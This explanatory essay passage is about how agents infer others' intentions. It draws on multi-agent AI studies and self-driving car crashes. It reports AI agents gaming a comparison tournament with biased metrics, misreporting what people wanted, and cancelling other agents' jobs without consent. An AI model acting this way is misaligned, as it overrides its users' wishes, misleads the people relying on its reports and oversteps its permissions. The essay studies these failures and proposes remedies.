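Anthropic suspects that successful coordination requires considering what others are thinking and having the judgement to stop or defer to a human when instructions are ambiguous. Newer models may be better at both, so comparing them with older ones can't show how much each contributed. A cleaner test would be to tell all three agents at the start what the others had been asked to do. If they still fought, misreading one another could not be the main cause. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, puts more weight on disposition and warns that as training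 makes agents more eager to complete their tasks, subtler mistakes may set off conflicts.

A truce between agents can harm their users. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a tournament that compared the performance of the backends in each language. In one of these, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and it won. The agents had understood one another well enough to end the conflict, but those working in Go and TypeScript abandoned what their users had asked for because of a procedure the users had never agreed to. In many other truces, the agents ended by asking a human to intervene, which leaves the decision with the people it affects.

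### Agents that speak for different people

Agents can also misjudge another party's wishes without being in conflict. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each serve a different person but share a resource. It tested five models in 77 scenarios and compared teams of agents with a single coordinator that served everyone.

In one set of 25 scenarios, groups of 4, 8 or 16 people delegated a shared food order or booking. One person in each group made a particular request, such as having only a side dish, or paying more of the bill so that the others owed less. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as teams whose agents could message each other. In nine scenarios the request concerned safety, such as eating early because of a medication schedule, and the coordinator did better there too.

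Agents in these teams made claims about people that the agents' information didn't support, which the researchers call fabrications. These occurred in 58% of team episodes with Opus 5 and 53% with Sonnet 5. None of these agents was scripted to lie, unlike the scout in Anthropic's earlier experiment. But someone relying on such a claim can't tell an agent's guess about what its colleague's user wants from a report of what that user said. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) found similar misrepresentations of what people intended and who had authority during a two-week trial of agents with real email accounts and file access.

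The fabrication rates depend on a Claude model's judgement. The researchers didn't check it against human judgements, and they didn't show that fabrications caused the poor results. They have better evidence about timing. In 94% to 99% of completed team episodes, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order. But the request was in that agent's context, the text it could take into account, in only 47% to 67% of episodes. In the other episodes where someone had sent the request, the agent placed the order before the message reached it.

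| Whether the request was in the agent's context | How often the final order honoured it |
| --- | --- |
| Yes | 56–68% |
| No | 19–36% |

These agents acted on an outdated belief about what the group wanted, and the message that would have corrected it was already on its way. To test this explanation, the researchers reran failed episodes under different rules. Under the original rules, 45.5% of the Opus 5 reruns and 30.3% of the Sonnet 5 reruns honoured the request, because outcomes vary a lot from run to run. When the software blocked orders until the agent had read its pending messages, the figures rose to 73.1% and 62.3%. Letting only a designated leader place the order made almost no difference.

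Even agents that had the request in context failed to honour it at least 32% of the time. Agents also failed to act on what they knew in a clinic where they booked urgent appointments for patients. In some scenarios, the facts that made a case urgent arrived over several calls. When Opus 5 teams failed to book these patients in time, the agent handling the case had all of those facts at its last action 57% of the time. Instructions that included acting on information from other callers and booking before ending the call raised the teams' success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%.

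In a third set of scenarios, researchers' agents shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Agents running GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, while Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never did. An agent that found its job gone might suspect sabotage, and could easily be wrong about its colleague's motive. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher for the group than other episodes of the same scenario, which is consistent with the agents making room for more valuable work, though an agent can do this and still treat a colleague badly.

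Agents can sometimes skip the inference if somebody tells them what matters. In a fourth environment, four agents shared the servers that test code before a release, and there wasn't time to merge everyone's changes. The teams merged changes worth 81% of the best possible plan with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, while the coordinator reached 92% and 93%. The researchers then gave the agents the release manager's order of priority and a leader whose first message dropped the lowest-priority change. The teams reached 97% with both models, although this test had only five episodes per scenario. Opus 5 agents did about as well with the priority list alone.

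### A bus that was expected to yield

Automated vehicles must continuously predict what other road users will do, and official investigations sometimes document their errors in detail. One such error concerned a bus driver's intention. On 14 February 2016, a Google self-driving car in Mountain View, California, had moved to the right-hand side of a wide lane to prepare for a turn. Sandbags around a storm drain blocked its path, so it stopped, let some vehicles pass, and began to edge back towards the centre at about 2 mph. It hit the side of a bus passing at 15 mph.

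The car had detected the bus. According to *Scenes from the streets* (2016), from Google's self-driving car project (now Waymo), the software predicted that the bus would yield because the car was ahead of it. The test driver, who was watching the bus in the mirror, expected the same. The bus driver may have assumed that the car would stay put. Each side's best action depended on what the other would do, and each seems to have expected the other to yield.

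The test driver also expected the bus to yield, but this was weak confirmation because the driver and the software relied on the same convention about who gives way. The bus's speed was better evidence. Shepardson (2016), in *Google Self-Driving Car Hits Bus in California Crash*, reported that the collision came three seconds after the car and its driver formed that expectation. At 15 mph a bus covers 66 feet in that time. A bus that was going to yield should have begun to slow down, and a car moving at 2 mph can stop almost at once.

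No one was injured, but the impact crumpled the car's front left side, flattened a tyre and tore off a radar unit, CBS News reported. Letting the bus pass would have taken a few seconds. If a collision is a thousand times as bad as waiting, the car should pull out only when it is more than 99.9% sure that the bus will yield. Google changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield. This corrects the estimate for buses, but the car would also need to keep checking whether a vehicle it expects to yield is slowing down.

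### A pedestrian whose history the software discarded

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The vehicle's software was wrong about both her intention and her motion. The US National Transportation Safety Board's official report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the software predicted in the last few seconds before the impact.

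The software classified each object, then predicted its path from a typical goal for that class and from the object's tracking history, which was the set of places where the sensors had already detected it. It usually assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object in the class "other" and treated it as stationary. Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it stopped using that object's tracking history.

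| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the test vehicle's way |
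| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the test vehicle's lane |

The woman was walking across the lanes the whole time. Her earlier positions were equally good evidence of this whether she was classified as a vehicle, a bicycle or a pedestrian, but the software discarded them each time it reclassified her. Pollock's observer of swans, by contrast, keeps the observations when giving up a generalisation. The equivalent in the codebase would be deleting the log of reverts whenever a new explanation of B became the preferred one.

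The history would have helped while the test vehicle still had room to stop. By 3.9 seconds before impact, the sensors had been detecting the woman for 1.7 seconds, long enough for someone walking at an ordinary pace to cover about 8 feet. A vehicle keeping to its lane doesn't move that far sideways. The test vehicle was still about 243 feet away and could have stopped in about 140 feet by braking within the software's own limits.

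The true explanation was also missing from the hypotheses the software considered. The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Its category for unknown objects was a poor safeguard against misspecification. The software was least cautious about these objects, because it treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the way.

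These errors only partly explain the crash. Once the software detected an emergency, it held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it worried about false alarms. It was also designed not to brake as hard as it could if that would make a collision less severe but not prevent it. The NTSB identifies the probable cause as the human operator's failure to monitor the road while looking at a phone, and says that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact. It also blames Uber's inadequate safety culture. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a collision.

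### A towed truck that pointed the wrong way

In the last case, the wrong inference was about motion alone. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) describes two collisions in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck driving straight along the central turning lane was pulling a pickup truck backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A driverless Waymo car came up from behind in that lane, predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly and hit it.

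The towed pickup had no intention to infer. Its position depended on how it was attached to the tow truck, whose driver intended to keep driving straight ahead. In *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), Waymo attributes its software's wrong prediction to the persistent mismatch between the directions in which the two vehicles pointed, but doesn't explain what path the software had predicted. The pickup's movement over the previous few seconds was probably the best guide to its path, since it had stayed at the same angle and position relative to the tow truck.

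As when an administrator rolls back files through B's account, something else was in control, and here the undercutting evidence was in plain view.

The tow truck didn't stop, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had passengers, nobody was hurt, and the damage was minor. For the fleet as a whole, the first collision was strong evidence against the software's prediction, but the second car used the same model and made the same mistake. Waymo began installing corrected software nine days later and had updated all 444 affected systems by 12 January 2024.

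### Signs and remedies

Some of these errors were detectable before they did harm, because the observer's record contained a sign that something was wrong. Paliskara and colleagues directly tested the remedy of checking for unread messages, and Uber adopted the remedy for lost history after the crash. The other remedies follow from the cases above and from the calculations about B, but nobody has tested them in these settings.

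| Failure | Case | Visible sign | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing candidate | Pedestrian away from a crosswalk | The best guess keeps changing, or every explanation had made the latest action unlikely | Treat "unknown" as a reason for caution, and look for a new explanation |
| Overconfidence | Bus expected to yield | The predicted response hasn't started when it should have | Decide in advance when the response should be visible, and wait if waiting is cheap |
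| Lost history | Pedestrian whose classification kept changing | Predictions start afresh whenever the label changes | Store observations separately from explanations, and apply all of them to each new explanation |
| Stale belief | Group order placed before a message arrived | There are unread messages, or events more recent than the belief | Check for new evidence immediately before any action that is hard to undo |
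| Hostile default | Coding agents with different target languages | The observer assumes hostility before considering conflicting instructions, or counts retaliation as proof | Ask what the other agent was told to do, record one's own provocations, and bring in a human before using force |
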